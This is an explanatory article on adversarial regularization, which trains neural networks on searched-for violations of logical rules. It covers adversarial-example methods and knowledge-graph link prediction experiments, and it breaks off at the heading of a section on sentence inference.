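# Adversarial regularization: training neural networks on searched-for violations of logical rules

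## Logical rules as training penalties, and why to search for violations

Adversarial regularization trains neural networks to follow logical rules. During training, a search procedure looks for inputs on which the network breaks a rule as badly as possible, and the training algorithm then adjusts the network to shrink the violation at those inputs. Regularization means adding terms to a training objective that steer a network towards some wanted property besides fitting its data. *Adversarial Sets for Regularising Neural Link Predictors* (Minervini, Demeester and colleagues, 2017) introduced this form of it for link prediction, the task of guessing missing facts in a database. Later work applied it to models that compare sentences, image classifiers and a controller for a gliding drone.

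A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. It turns a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into another list, such as a score for each possible label. Training it requires examples with correct answers and a loss, which is a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from those answers. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and training consists of many such steps, each on a small batch of examples. With the weights held fixed, the gradient can also be computed with respect to the input, which shows how to change the input to raise the loss. The search in adversarial regularization usually uses this second kind of gradient.

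Ordinary training scores each answer separately and doesn't check whether the answers are consistent with one another. A model can give a high score to "a cat is a feline" and "a feline is an animal" but a low score to "a cat is an animal". Minervini and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the training data contain no inconsistency, because the model scores each pair independently. Larger models still have this problem. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) found that, in all three language model families tested, consistency on transitivity often fell as the models grew, although larger models are not necessarily worse reasoners overall. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 86% for consistency on reformulated questions in propositional logic and 50% on those with nested negation ("it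 is not the case that X is not Y").

### From a rule to a number

The cat example breaks a rule that one can write down exactly:

$$\text{is-a}(X_1, X_2) \;\wedge\; \text{is-a}(X_2, X_3) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{is-a}(X_1, X_3)$$

The part before the arrow is the body, the part after it is the head, and $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are variables that can stand for anything in the model's domain. Replacing them with cat, feline and animal gives one instance of the rule. The rule covers every instance, so a single failure makes it false.

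Checking an instance with a yes or a no is easy, but it gives training nothing to work with, since a yes-or-no verdict has no useful gradient. Minervini and colleagues therefore compare scores. If the body holds, the head must hold as well, so the head's score should be at least as high as the body's. The amount by which it falls short is the inconsistency loss:

$$\text{inconsistency loss} = \max\big(0,\; \text{score(body)} - \text{score(head)}\big)$$

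The loss is zero when the head scores at least as high as the body, and it grows in step with the shortfall.

This body joins two conditions with "and", so their scores must be combined into one. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to "a cat is a feline", 0.8 to "a feline is an animal" and 0.3 to "a cat is an animal". Minervini and colleagues use the minimum, so the body scores 0.8 and the inconsistency loss is 0.5. The other common choice is the product, which gives a body score of 0.72 and a loss of 0.42.

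The choice affects the next gradient step more than the size of the loss. Under the minimum, the step pushes the 0.8 down and the 0.3 up, while the 0.9 gets no gradient. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, call such operations single-passing and criticize them because the computer evaluates every condition but the network learns from only one. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*. The product gives both conditions a gradient, each in proportion to the other's score, but in a long chain of conditions those factors multiply and the gradient can shrink towards zero. Formulas that also contain "or", "not" and numerical comparisons need a fuller translation, which the constraint language DL2 provided in 2019.

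The loss is also zero whenever the rule's body scores low. A network could therefore satisfy transitivity perfectly by giving every pair a low score, and only the ordinary loss on the data prevents this.

### Average case and worst case

An inconsistency loss covers one instance of a rule. Because the rule applies to every instance, the losses would have to be summed over all of them, which is rarely possible. Minervini and colleagues used a subset of WordNet, a lexical database of English, with 40,943 entries, so a transitivity rule over three variables has about 69 trillion instances.

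The average-case penalty saves computation by averaging the losses of some instances, drawn at random or taken from the training data. Van Krieken and colleagues note that two batches can then assign different truth values to the same "for all" statement, so the computed value no longer establishes whether the rule holds.

Suppose that one instance in 10,000 violates a rule by 0.9 and that the network satisfies the rule on all the others. The average penalty is then 0.00009, which is negligible next to a data loss of, say, 0.1. A random batch of 100 instances contains a violating one about 1% of the time, so the penalty and its gradient are exactly zero in about 99 of every 100 training steps. Increasing the penalty's weight has no effect on those steps.

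The worst-case penalty is the inconsistency loss at the most violating instance that a search can find. In the toy example, a successful search returns 0.9 at every step until training has repaired the fault. Minervini and colleagues give this as their reason for no longer using random entities, which often satisfy the rule already, so the model learns little from them. However, a search that gets stuck returns a penalty of zero, which looks the same as the result for a network with no violations left.

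Van Krieken and colleagues describe a family of averages that fall between the two penalties. They raise each violation to a power $p$, take the mean, and then take the $p$-th root. With $p = 1$ this is the plain average. With $p = 2$ the toy example gives 0.009, a hundred times the plain average, and as $p$ grows the result approaches the worst violation. These averages still depend on the bad instance being in the batch.

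Van Krieken and colleagues also object to penalizing only the worst instance. If the rule is that all ravens are black, a network that correctly classifies a raven splashed with red paint as a red raven violates it, and a worst-case penalty would push only against that correct judgement. Rules of thumb are therefore poorly suited to a worst-case penalty. Transitivity of "is a" suits it much better, because any exception would be a mistake in the data.

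### Adversarial examples

The search procedure came from work on image classifiers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) described inputs, now called adversarial examples, that look just like ordinary images but that a network misclassifies. The paper's tentative explanation, which resembles the toy calculation, is that these inputs may be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to virtually every test image.

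Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a cheap recipe for finding them, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Given an image $x$ with correct label $y$, network weights $\theta$ and a loss $L$, the method moves every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

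Their explanation of why this works also shows why random noise does not. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, the number in a small image of a handwritten digit, and every weight has magnitude $m$. Moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in its worst direction changes the score by $784\,\varepsilon m$. If each pixel instead moves by $\varepsilon$ in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel, so the total change has mean zero and a typical size of $28\,\varepsilon m$. The gap widens as the input gets larger.

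Goodfellow and colleagues compared searching with random sampling on handwritten digits. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Training with random noise of the same maximum size barely changed this, giving 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Training on FGSM images, regenerated continually against the current weights, reduced the error to 17.9%. The test used the same attack as the training, so 17.9% makes the network look more robust than it is in general, but the result is still strong evidence that searching for perturbations works better than sampling them at random.

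FGSM takes one step and stops. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a stronger search, projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point near the image, takes a small step uphill on the loss, moves the result back into the allowed region if the step has left it, and repeats:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

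Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes, and $\Pi$ stands for the move back into the region. (The name says "descent" although the search climbs, because climbing on a loss is the same as descending on its negative.) Mądry and colleagues put attack and training into one objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

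With the weights fixed, the adversary solves the inner maximization by finding the change $\delta$ that increases the loss most. The outer minimization is ordinary training, except that the network trains on the altered images. In practice, the algorithm alternates between searching for these changes and taking a gradient step on the weights at the points it found.

If the inner maximum is small, no permitted change to the input can produce a large loss. But PGD only approximates that maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no method using gradients alone would find much higher losses, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks could exist.

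*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts that many defences turned out to rely on gradient masking, which means that the network's gradients were too uninformative to guide the search to adversarial examples that still existed. AutoAttack, a set of different attacks that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, has since become a standard test. Gradient masking could also affect rule penalties, so when a gradient search finds a penalty of zero, the rule may still be violated at points the search missed.

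Searching finds far more violations than random sampling does, and the gap is as wide for rules as it is for labels. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary digit classifier that got 99.30% of test images right. They then checked it against a smoothness rule, which requires that no output change by more than 0.05 if no pixel changes by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network satisfied the rule 85.64% of the time on randomly altered images, but only 0.49% of the time on altered images found with PGD.

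### When the target is a broken rule

That smoothness rule doesn't involve the correct label, which is the main change when the adversary searches for rule violations. Adversarial training uses the label $y$ in its search for changes that push the network away from the right answer. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, showed that the search can work without labels. They look for the small change to the input that moves the network's prediction furthest from its prediction on the unaltered input, so the method works on unlabelled data. The search has to start from a tiny random displacement because the gradient is zero at the unaltered input, where the two predictions coincide. They also trained with the same penalty at random displacements instead of searched ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with 4,000 labelled examples, test error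 was 18.56% with random displacements and 14.87% with searched ones.

For a general rule, the objective keeps the ordinary loss on labelled data and adds a searched penalty. In the form that Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, gave it, leaving aside their extra condition that the sentences be plausible, this is

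$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{data}}(\theta) + \lambda \max_{S} \,\text{inconsistency loss}(S; \theta)$$

where $S$ assigns concrete inputs to the rule's variables and $\lambda$ sets how much the rule counts against the data. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues used nearly the same objective in 2026, and set $\lambda$ from the ratio of the two gradients' sizes so that neither term drowns the other.

The second term, the inconsistency loss, needs no labels. If a model accepts that "the girl plays with a red ball" entails "the girl plays with a ball", and that this entails "the girl plays", but denies that the first entails the last, at least one of its judgments is wrong. The loss doesn't identify which one. In the cat example with the minimum, the gradient raises the score of "a cat is an animal" and lowers the score of "a feline is an animal" with equal strength, though the second score should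 not fall. If the training facts include felines being animals, the data loss corrects this by resisting the downward push, so the head's score has to rise instead. Rules with little related labelled data lack this correction.

A violation may also involve several inputs at once. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank's loan model: if the model denies somebody a loan and that person's income then falls, it should still deny the loan. Detecting a violation of this rule takes two runs of the model, and other rules take more. Christakis and colleagues looked for violations by drawing inputs at random and transforming them, with no gradient search. A neural network that predicts whether offenders will re-offend broke 7 of the 12 rules they wrote for it, so sampling is enough to find violations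 when they are this common.

When a rule has several inputs, the adversary has to search over all of them together. For the transitivity rule, it must choose three objects, so if the model represents each one as 100 numbers, the adversary adjusts 300 numbers at once. The middle object appears in both conditions of the body, so a change that raises the model's score for "a cat is a feline" can lower its score for "a feline is an animal". When "and" is computed as the minimum, each uphill step raises whichever of these two scores is currently lower and reduces the score of the head.

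## Knowledge graphs, 2015 to 2017: from sampled facts to adversarial inputs

A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as a triple, made up of a relation and the two entities it connects, such as capital(France, Paris). WordNet has this form, and so does Freebase, a large collection of general facts about the world. Both are incomplete, and link prediction tries to fill the gaps by scoring every possible triple so that missing facts rank above falsehoods. The models in this section represent each entity and relation as a vector, a list of tens or hundreds of numbers adjusted during training. A short formula computes a triple's score from its vectors.

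Some relations imply others, so anyone who is a professor at a university is also an employee there. A person can write that rule down in a minute, but a model may need many examples to learn it. Tim Rocktäschel and Sebastian Riedel co-authored three papers, from 2015, 2016 and 2017, on building such rules into training. The 2015 penalty applied to facts about particular entities, the 2016 penalty applied only to the relation vectors, and the 2017 penalty applied to inputs chosen by an adversary.

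### Penalties on sampled facts

*Injecting Logical Background Knowledge into Embeddings for Relation Extraction* (Rocktäschel, Singh and Riedel, 2015) uses a table with a row for each of 41,913 pairs of entities and a column for each of 4,111 relations. Of these relations, 151 came from Freebase and the other 3,960 were textual patterns from New York Times articles, such as "X, co-founder of Y". The model learns a vector for each pair and each relation. To get the probability that a relation holds for a pair, it takes the dot product of their vectors and maps it to a number between 0 and 1.

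They computed the probability of a rule from the probabilities of its parts:

$$P(A \Rightarrow B) = 1 - P(A)\,\big(1 - P(B)\big)$$

The penalty is the negative logarithm of the rule's probability. If the model gives the body 0.9 and the head 0.3, the rule has probability 0.37 and the penalty is 0.99. Raising the head to 0.9 increases the rule's probability to 0.91 and reduces the penalty to 0.09.

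A rule such as "'co-founder of' implies 'founder of'" covers every pair in the table. In each pass through the data, the training algorithm applied the penalty to every pair that had at least one of the rule's facts in the training set, and to an equal number of randomly drawn pairs that had none. This is an average-case penalty, and the computation it requires grows with the number of rules times the number of facts.

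The rules helped most when facts were scarce. Rocktäschel and colleagues mined candidate rules from a trained model and hand-picked 36 of the top 100. They then removed every Freebase fact from the training data and tested whether the model could recover the Freebase relations from the text patterns and the rules. Without rules, the model's weighted mean average precision, which is 1 when every true fact ranks above every false one, was 0.03. Applying the rules by pure deduction scored 0.10, adding the deduced facts to the training data scored 0.33, and the penalty scored 0.38. However, the rules came from a model trained with the Freebase facts, so they contained some information from the removed facts. Once the training data included more than about 30% of the Freebase facts, the penalty added little, and on the full data it raised the score from 0.64 to 0.66.

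The penalty also helped the model distinguish rules from their converses. For example, "professor at" implies "employee at", but "employee at" should not imply "professor at". Averaged over the 36 rules, the model trained with the penalty assigned a probability of 0.97 to the rules and 0.49 to their converses. Without the penalty, the averages were 0.94 and 0.81, which suggests that the model had mostly learned that the two relations in a rule were similar.

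One weakness was that training could satisfy the rule for one entity pair by moving that pair's vector while barely changing the relation vectors. This can happen because the penalty for an instance depends on the vectors of both relations and of the entity pair, so gradient steps change all three. The model may then still break the rule for the next pair. Rocktäschel and colleagues saw this risk and proposed, as future work, a method that would change only the relation vectors.

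KALE, which Guo and colleagues published in 2016, used the same general approach with a different model, TransE. TransE represents a relation as a vector that, when added to the first entity's vector, should give the second's. KALE-Pre, one version of the method, uses the rules to deduce new facts and adds them to the training data. KALE-Joint, the other version, trains on facts and rules together. Minervini and colleagues describe it as choosing the entities for its rule instances at random from the data.

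### Ordering the relation vectors

Demeester, Rocktäschel and Riedel (2016), in *Lifted Rule Injection for Relation Embeddings*, removed the entities from the penalty altogether. They kept the 2015 scoring formula, in which a relation vector $r$ and a pair vector $t$ give the score $\sum_i r_i t_i$, and required every component of every pair vector to lie between 0 and 1. Now take the rule "is a man" implies "is mortal", with relation vectors $p$ and $q$. The body outscores the head by

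$$\sum_i (p_i - q_i)\, t_i$$

Since no $t_i$ is negative, this sum can't be positive if every component of $p$ is at most as large as the matching component of $q$. This ordering of the two relation vectors thus guarantees that the rule holds for every pair of entities, including pairs absent from the training data.

The penalty encourages this ordering:

$$L = \sum_i \max\big(0,\; p_i - q_i + 0.01\big)$$

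The margin of 0.01 keeps the gradient nonzero until the ordering holds. Demeester and colleagues derived the penalty as an upper bound on the sampled penalty. If the components of $t$ are rescaled to add up to 1, the shortfall on any one pair is a weighted average of the differences $p_i - q_i$. The loss is convex, so the loss of an average is never more than the average of the losses. The total loss over all pairs is therefore at most a constant times $L$, and $L$ contains no entities. They call $L$ a lifted loss, after the term in logic for reasoning about whole classes of objects at once.

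Adding rules increases training time only slightly. On a single processor core, one pass through the data took 6.33 seconds with no rules, 6.76 seconds with 36 rules and 6.97 seconds with 427, so the largest set added about 10%.

Accuracy improved modestly. Demeester and colleagues took 427 candidate rules from WordNet (which lists a diplomat as a kind of official, for example) and picked the 36 good ones by hand. On the New York Times data, weighted mean average precision was 0.65 for the unrestricted model, 0.67 when the pair vectors had to lie between 0 and 1, and 0.69 when the 36 rules were added. Half of the improvement therefore came from the restriction. None of the 36 rules had a test relation as its head, so any contribution they made was indirect.

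The evidence that the model learned the direction of the rules is stronger. With rules, it gave "parent" an average score of 0.96 for pairs listed as "father", and "father" a score of 0.00 for pairs listed as "parent". Without rules, the scores were 0.72 and 0.89, so the model had the implication backwards. Across all 36 rules, the average scores were 0.95 in the rule's direction and 0.28 in reverse with rules, compared with 0.74 and 0.70 without them.

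Demeester and colleagues also repeated the 2015 experiment with no Freebase facts. Their method scored 0.35, slightly below the earlier 0.38, but did better once the training data held more than 7.5% of the Freebase facts. They attribute this advantage to a different training loss for the facts, which compares a true fact with a false one instead of scoring each separately. The comparison with the 2015 method therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the lifted penalty. They add that the 2015 formula assumes that a rule's body and head are independent. If two relations are different names for the same thing, and a fact has probability 0.5 under each name, the formula gives the rule a probability of 0.75, although the rule is certain to hold.

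The method covers only rules with a single condition in the body, which excludes transitivity. The argument also depends on one scoring formula.

### Searching over vectors instead of entities

Minervini and colleagues still aimed to make a rule hold everywhere in the space of entity vectors, but they replaced the hand-made bound with a search that works for any scoring formula. They call the method Adversarial Set Regularisation (ASR). The model needs only an encoder, which looks up the vector $h$ of each entity, and a scoring formula that takes the two entity vectors and the relation vector.

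They tested two such formulas. DistMult multiplies the three vectors component by component and adds up the results:

$$\phi_r(h_1, h_2) = \sum_i r_i\, h_{1,i}\, h_{2,i}$$

Swapping $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes nothing, so DistMult gives "Paris is the capital of France" and "France is the capital of Paris" the same score. ComplEx corrects this by using complex numbers, which have a real part (marked R below) and an imaginary part (marked I). Its score is the real part of $\sum_i r_i h_{1,i} \overline{h_{2,i}}$, where the bar flips the sign of the imaginary part. Written out in ordinary numbers, component $i$ contributes

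$$r_i^R\big(h_{1,i}^R h_{2,i}^R + h_{1,i}^I h_{2,i}^I\big) + r_i^I\big(h_{1,i}^R h_{2,i}^I - h_{1,i}^I h_{2,i}^R\big)$$

The first bracket stays the same when the two entities swap places, and the second changes sign. The imaginary part of a relation vector therefore makes the score depend on the order of the entities, and a relation whose vector has no imaginary part is symmetric.

Knowledge graphs list only true facts, so the training algorithm makes false ones by replacing one entity of a true triple with another. The data loss, which Minervini and colleagues call the fact loss, is $\max(0, 1 - y\phi)$, where $y$ is 1 for a listed triple and −1 for an altered one. A model could lower this loss by making the entity vectors longer, which inflates every score. To prevent this, Minervini and colleagues confine the entity vectors to the unit cube, where every component lies between 0 and 1,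 or to the unit sphere, where every vector has length 1.

The adversary searches this same region. The vectors it chooses for a rule's variables lie in the cube or on the sphere and need not belong to any entity. Because these vectors vary continuously, the adversary can follow a gradient, whereas choosing among real entities, which are discrete, would mean trying combinations one by one.

Because the adversary's vectors do not come from the encoder, the inconsistency loss contains no entity vectors that training could adjust. Training can reduce the loss only by changing the relation vectors, which is the effect Rocktäschel and colleagues had hoped for in 2015. However, the adversary may produce vectors that resemble no entity, and the relation vectors then have to satisfy the rule for those as well.

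The objective is the fact loss plus a weighted worst-case penalty. If there are several rules, each has its own adversary and inconsistency loss. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Give the relation and entity vectors random starting values.
2. Start the adversary at the vectors of randomly drawn entities, one for each variable in the rule.
3. Hold the model fixed. Move the adversary's vectors back into the allowed region if they have left it, compute the gradient of the inconsistency loss with respect to them, and take a step uphill. Do this $\tau_a$ times.
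4. Hold the adversary's vectors fixed. Put the entity vectors back into the allowed region and take a step downhill on the full objective, changing both relations and entities. Do this $\tau_d$ times.
5. Go back to step 2 and repeat, 100 times in all.

In the cube, moving a vector back means setting every component below 0 to 0 and every component above 1 to 1. On the sphere, it means dividing the vector by its length. Minervini and colleagues tried 1 and 10 for both step counts, and penalty weights from 1 to 10,000. For their synthetic tests they fixed $\tau_a$ at 1 and $\tau_d$ at 10, so the search took a single gradient step from randomly drawn entities, which is a very weak adversary by the standards of later work on adversarial training.

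### The exact worst case

For simple rules no search is necessary, because algebra gives the worst case directly. Take the rule $b(X_1, X_2) \Rightarrow r(X_1, X_2)$ in DistMult. The amount by which the body outscores the head is

$$\sum_i b_i h_{1,i} h_{2,i} - \sum_i r_i h_{1,i} h_{2,i} = \sum_i \delta_i\, h_{1,i} h_{2,i}, \qquad \delta_i = b_i - r_i$$

The adversary wants to make this sum as large as possible.

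In the unit cube, each product $h_{1,i} h_{2,i}$ lies between 0 and 1, and the adversary can set each one independently of the others. It sets the product to 1 wherever $\delta_i$ is positive and to 0 wherever $\delta_i$ is negative. The worst case is therefore

$$J^{\max}_{\text{cube}} = \sum_i \max(0,\, b_i - r_i)$$

On the unit sphere, components may be negative, so a product can be −1 as well as 1, but the length limit ties the components together. The sum can't exceed the largest $|\delta_i|$ times $\sum_i |h_{1,i} h_{2,i}|$, and for two vectors of length 1 that last sum is at most 1 (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The adversary reaches the limit by putting all of both vectors' length into the component with the largest $|\delta_i|$ and choosing the signs to match:

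$$J^{\max}_{\text{sphere}} = \max_i |b_i - r_i|$$

For example, if $b = (0.9, 0.2, -0.1)$ and $r = (0.5, 0.6, -0.4)$, then $\delta = (0.4, -0.4, 0.3)$. In the cube, the worst case is $0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7$, which the adversary reaches when both entity vectors are $(1, 0, 1)$. On the sphere, the worst case is 0.4, which the adversary reaches when both vectors are $(1, 0, 0)$, or when one is $(0, 1, 0)$ and the other is $(0, -1, 0)$.

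A sampled pair of entities can easily miss the fault. The vectors $(0.2, 0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.3, 0.8, 0.2)$ lie in the cube, and for them the sum is $0.024 - 0.288 + 0.006 = -0.258$. The head outscores the body, so the inconsistency loss is zero and the training step does not correct the violation, even though the model breaks the rule by 0.7 elsewhere.

The example shows a defect in the sphere formula. The formula depends only on the size of $b_i - r_i$, not its sign, so it gives "b implies r" and "r implies b" the same penalty. The penalty reaches zero only when the two relation vectors are identical, and the model then treats the relations as equivalent. This happens because the sphere contains the mirror image of every vector. If some pair $(h_1, h_2)$ gives $r$ a higher score than $b$, then $(-h_1, h_2)$ flips the sign of both scores and gives $b$ the higher one, so no relation can outscore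 another on every pair.

In the cube, the penalty is zero when $b_i \le r_i$ in every component. Raising $r$ to $(0.9, 0.6, -0.1)$ achieves this in the example. The rule "b implies r" then holds for all vectors in the cube, while the converse is still violated by 0.4. On the sphere, the penalty for "b implies r" would still be 0.4 because $r$ exceeds $b$ in the second component, even though a one-way implication allows this.

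The cube condition is the same ordering that Demeester and colleagues imposed on relation vectors in 2016. Minervini and colleagues show that the lifted loss is the special case of their cube formula in which one vector stands for the pair of entities and the other is all ones. Apart from the small margin, the lifted loss is therefore the exact worst case over the cube, although it had looked like only a bound.

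ComplEx has closed forms too. With $\delta_i$ now complex, the sphere formula is the largest absolute value $|\delta_i|$, and the cube formula is

$$J^{\max}_{\text{cube}} = \sum_i \Big[\max(0,\, \delta_i^R) + \max(\delta_i^R,\, |\delta_i^I|)\Big]$$

This is zero when the real parts of $b$ are no larger than those of $r$ and the imaginary parts are equal. The body and the head then have the same direction-dependent part of the score and can differ only in the symmetric part. For the symmetry rule $r(X_1, X_2) \Rightarrow r(X_2, X_1)$, the cube penalty is $2\sum_i |r_i^I|$, so training pushes the imaginary part towards zero. DistMult satisfies this rule by construction, so its penalty is zero.

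Closed forms remove the inner loop, along with its learning rate and step count, and they can't get stuck. On small synthetic data, Minervini and colleagues found that runs using closed forms took about a fifth as long as iterative runs, but they gave no timings for Freebase or WordNet. The derivations cover rules with one condition in the body, so transitivity, which has two, still needs the search.

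### Tests on synthetic rules

For a controlled test, Minervini and colleagues generated small knowledge bases of 30 entities, 15 relations and 135 training facts, and made up 10 rules of one type at a time. The training facts contained no evidence for the rules. The test set paired each fact implied by the rules with a false one. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 means every true fact ranks above every false one and a random ranking scores about 50. The table shows averages over 10 runs with entity vectors in the unit cube.

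| Rule | DistMult: no rules | Search | Closed form | ComplEx: no rules | Search | Closed form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ is symmetric | 96.0 | 95.9 | 97.3 | 45.0 | 90.6 | 91.7 |
| $r$ implies $s$ | 59.2 | 86.3 | 85.0 | 60.8 | 85.8 | 83.6 |
| $r$ implies $s$ with the two entities swapped | 59.6 | 76.6 | 76.9 | 54.7 | 87.5 | 80.2 |
| $r$ is transitive | 45.0 | 65.9 | – | 40.9 | 54.8 | – |
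| $r$ followed by $s$ implies $t$ | 41.9 | 44.9 | – | 39.1 | 40.3 | – |

The penalty transfers simple rules into the models, though DistMult gains nothing on symmetry because it is already symmetric. Rules that chain two conditions are harder. When they involve three different relations, the models with the penalty still scored below chance in the cube. On the sphere they did a little better on these rules, at 49.8 for DistMult and 45.4 for ComplEx. The sphere was worse for the two implications between different relations, as expected from the algebra. On the plain implication, DistMult with the search scored 79.2 on the sphere, against 86.3 in the cube.

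More surprisingly, the exact, closed-form worst case did no better than one gradient step from random entities. In the cube the two methods were close, except that ComplEx did worse with the closed form on the implication with swapped arguments. On the sphere the closed form was consistently weaker, by 10 points for DistMult on the plain implication. One possible explanation is that the exact maximum ranges over the whole region, including points far from any entity, while a short search from real entities' vectors penalizes violations closer to them. Another is that, on the sphere, the exact penalty pushes the two relations to be equal, and a weak search does so less strongly. Minervini and colleagues did not test either explanation.

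### Freebase and WordNet

The main experiment used FB122, a part of Freebase about people, places and sports that Guo and colleagues had released with KALE. It has 9,738 entities, 122 relations, 91,638 training facts and 47 rules. One rule is that a country's capital lies within that country. Another is that people speak the official language of their country of nationality. This second rule has many exceptions, but a worst-case penalty treats it as strictly as the first.

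Each test hides one entity of a true fact, and the model ranks all entities as candidates for the gap, except other answers known to be correct. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages one divided by the position of the right answer, so first place counts 1, second 0.5 and tenth 0.1. Of the test facts, 6,186 follow from the known facts by the rules and 5,057 do not.

| Model | All test facts | Deducible from the rules | Not deducible |
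|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.480 | 0.630 | 0.296 |
| KALE-Pre | 0.523 | 0.713 | 0.291 |
| KALE-Joint | 0.523 | 0.684 | 0.325 |
| DistMult | 0.628 | 0.874 | 0.313 |
| DistMult with search | 0.675 | 0.948 | 0.330 |
| DistMult with closed form | 0.669 | 0.933 | 0.337 |
| ComplEx | 0.641 | 0.887 | 0.329 |
| ComplEx with search | 0.698 | 0.984 | 0.338 |
| ComplEx with closed form | 0.680 | 0.954 | 0.339 |

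The search raised the MRR of ComplEx from 0.641 to 0.698, and over 90% of that gain came from the deducible facts. On those facts, MRR rose from 0.887 to 0.984, which is nearly perfect. But a simple program that applied the 47 rules to the known facts would derive all of these facts, and Minervini and colleagues did not include such a program as a baseline. The result shows that the penalty puts the rules into the vectors, so the model needs no separate reasoning step when it answers.

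The facts that don't follow from the rules are a better test of whether the rules improved the model's general knowledge. On these facts, ComplEx's score rose from 0.329 to 0.338, but the share of right answers ranked in the top ten fell slightly, from 46.2% to 45.9% for ComplEx and from 45.3% to 44.9% for DistMult.

On WordNet the method made no significant difference. ComplEx scored 0.942 with and without the rules, and DistMult went from 0.850 to 0.851. The WordNet rules mostly state that one relation is the reverse of another, for example that if a wheel is part of a car, the car has a wheel as a part. ComplEx had learned these rules from the 141,442 training facts without the penalty, and already scored 0.996 on the deducible facts. Minervini and colleagues then kept only a fraction of the training facts for the relations that the rules predict. With 20% of those facts, the penalty raised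 the MRR from 0.356 to 0.366, and with 50% from 0.538 to 0.540. The gains were small and, as in the 2015 experiments, shrank as the data grew.

### Did the search matter?

ComplEx trained with ASR ranks facts better than KALE. Minervini and colleagues write that ASR also improves DistMult and ComplEx by a larger proportion than KALE improves TransE, which would suggest that training on searched instances helps more than training on random ones.

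The paper's own results are mixed on whether the search improves models more than KALE does. On all the FB122 test facts, KALE raised the MRR of TransE by 9.0%, while the search raised that of ComplEx by 8.9% and that of DistMult by 7.5%. For right answers in the top ten, the gain was 5.3% for ComplEx, 3.7% for KALE-Joint and 3.2% for DistMult. On the facts that the rules can't deduce, KALE-Joint gained 9.8% and ComplEx 2.7%. On WordNet, KALE-Joint raised TransE from 0.453 to 0.662, while the search left ComplEx unchanged.

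The claim has some support, because TransE had far more room to improve. ComplEx closed about 16% of the gap to a perfect score on FB122, and KALE closed about 8%. Which method looks better therefore depends on how one measures improvement, because the two methods build on different base models. The choice of scoring formula can also matter more than the rules. *Knowledge Reasoning via Jointly Modeling Knowledge Graphs and Soft Rules* (2023) includes a comparison on FB15K, another part of Freebase, in which KALE has an MRR of 0.518 and plain ComplEx, with no rules, has 0.627.

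The missing experiment is a run with the same model, rules and penalty, but with random vectors in place of searched ones. It would have been easy to do, because setting the number of uphill steps to zero in the algorithm leaves the adversary at the vectors of randomly drawn entities. Miyato and colleagues ran the equivalent control for images in the same year and found a clear advantage for the search. For knowledge graphs, the gain over models without rules is well supported, but how much of it comes from searching is unknown. That share could be small, given that the exact maximum did worse than the approximate search on FB122.

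A later result suggests that much of the gain on deducible facts was possible without supplying the rules. *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language* (2019) tested GNTP, a neural theorem prover that learns its own rules from the facts, on the same data. Without any of the 47 rules, GNTP reached an MRR of 0.977 on the deducible facts, close to the 0.984 of ComplEx with the search, and 0.678 overall. It learned, for example, that "spouse" is symmetric and that a place shares the time zone of the larger place that contains it. The training facts must therefore contain plenty of evidence for such rules, and ASR will be more useful where that evidence is scarce, as in the synthetic tests.

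All these scores measure how well a model ranks true facts. Minervini and colleagues did not report how often the trained models still broke the rules, which is the quantity the adversary was maximizing. A model can rank true facts well and still break the rules. Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion*, tested seven embedding models, including TransE, DistMult and ComplEx, on two small ontologies (knowledge bases with explicit logical axioms). They used an automatic reasoner to sort candidate statements into those the axioms prove, those they contradict, and those they leave open. The weakest of their four criteria requires only that every provable statement outscore every contradictory one, and a stricter one requires the open statements to score in between.

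They found that good ranking did not imply logical faithfulness and that none of the seven models was faithful on all the criteria. One reason is that training usually treats any altered triple as false, so it lowers the scores of true facts missing from the database along with those of real contradictions. In ASR this works directly against the rules, because a fact that a rule implies but the database omits can be used as a negative example. When Mashkova and Hoehndorf replaced the random negatives with actual contradictions, faithfulness improved and ranking accuracy fell.

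## Sentence inference, 2018: searching for contradictory judgements

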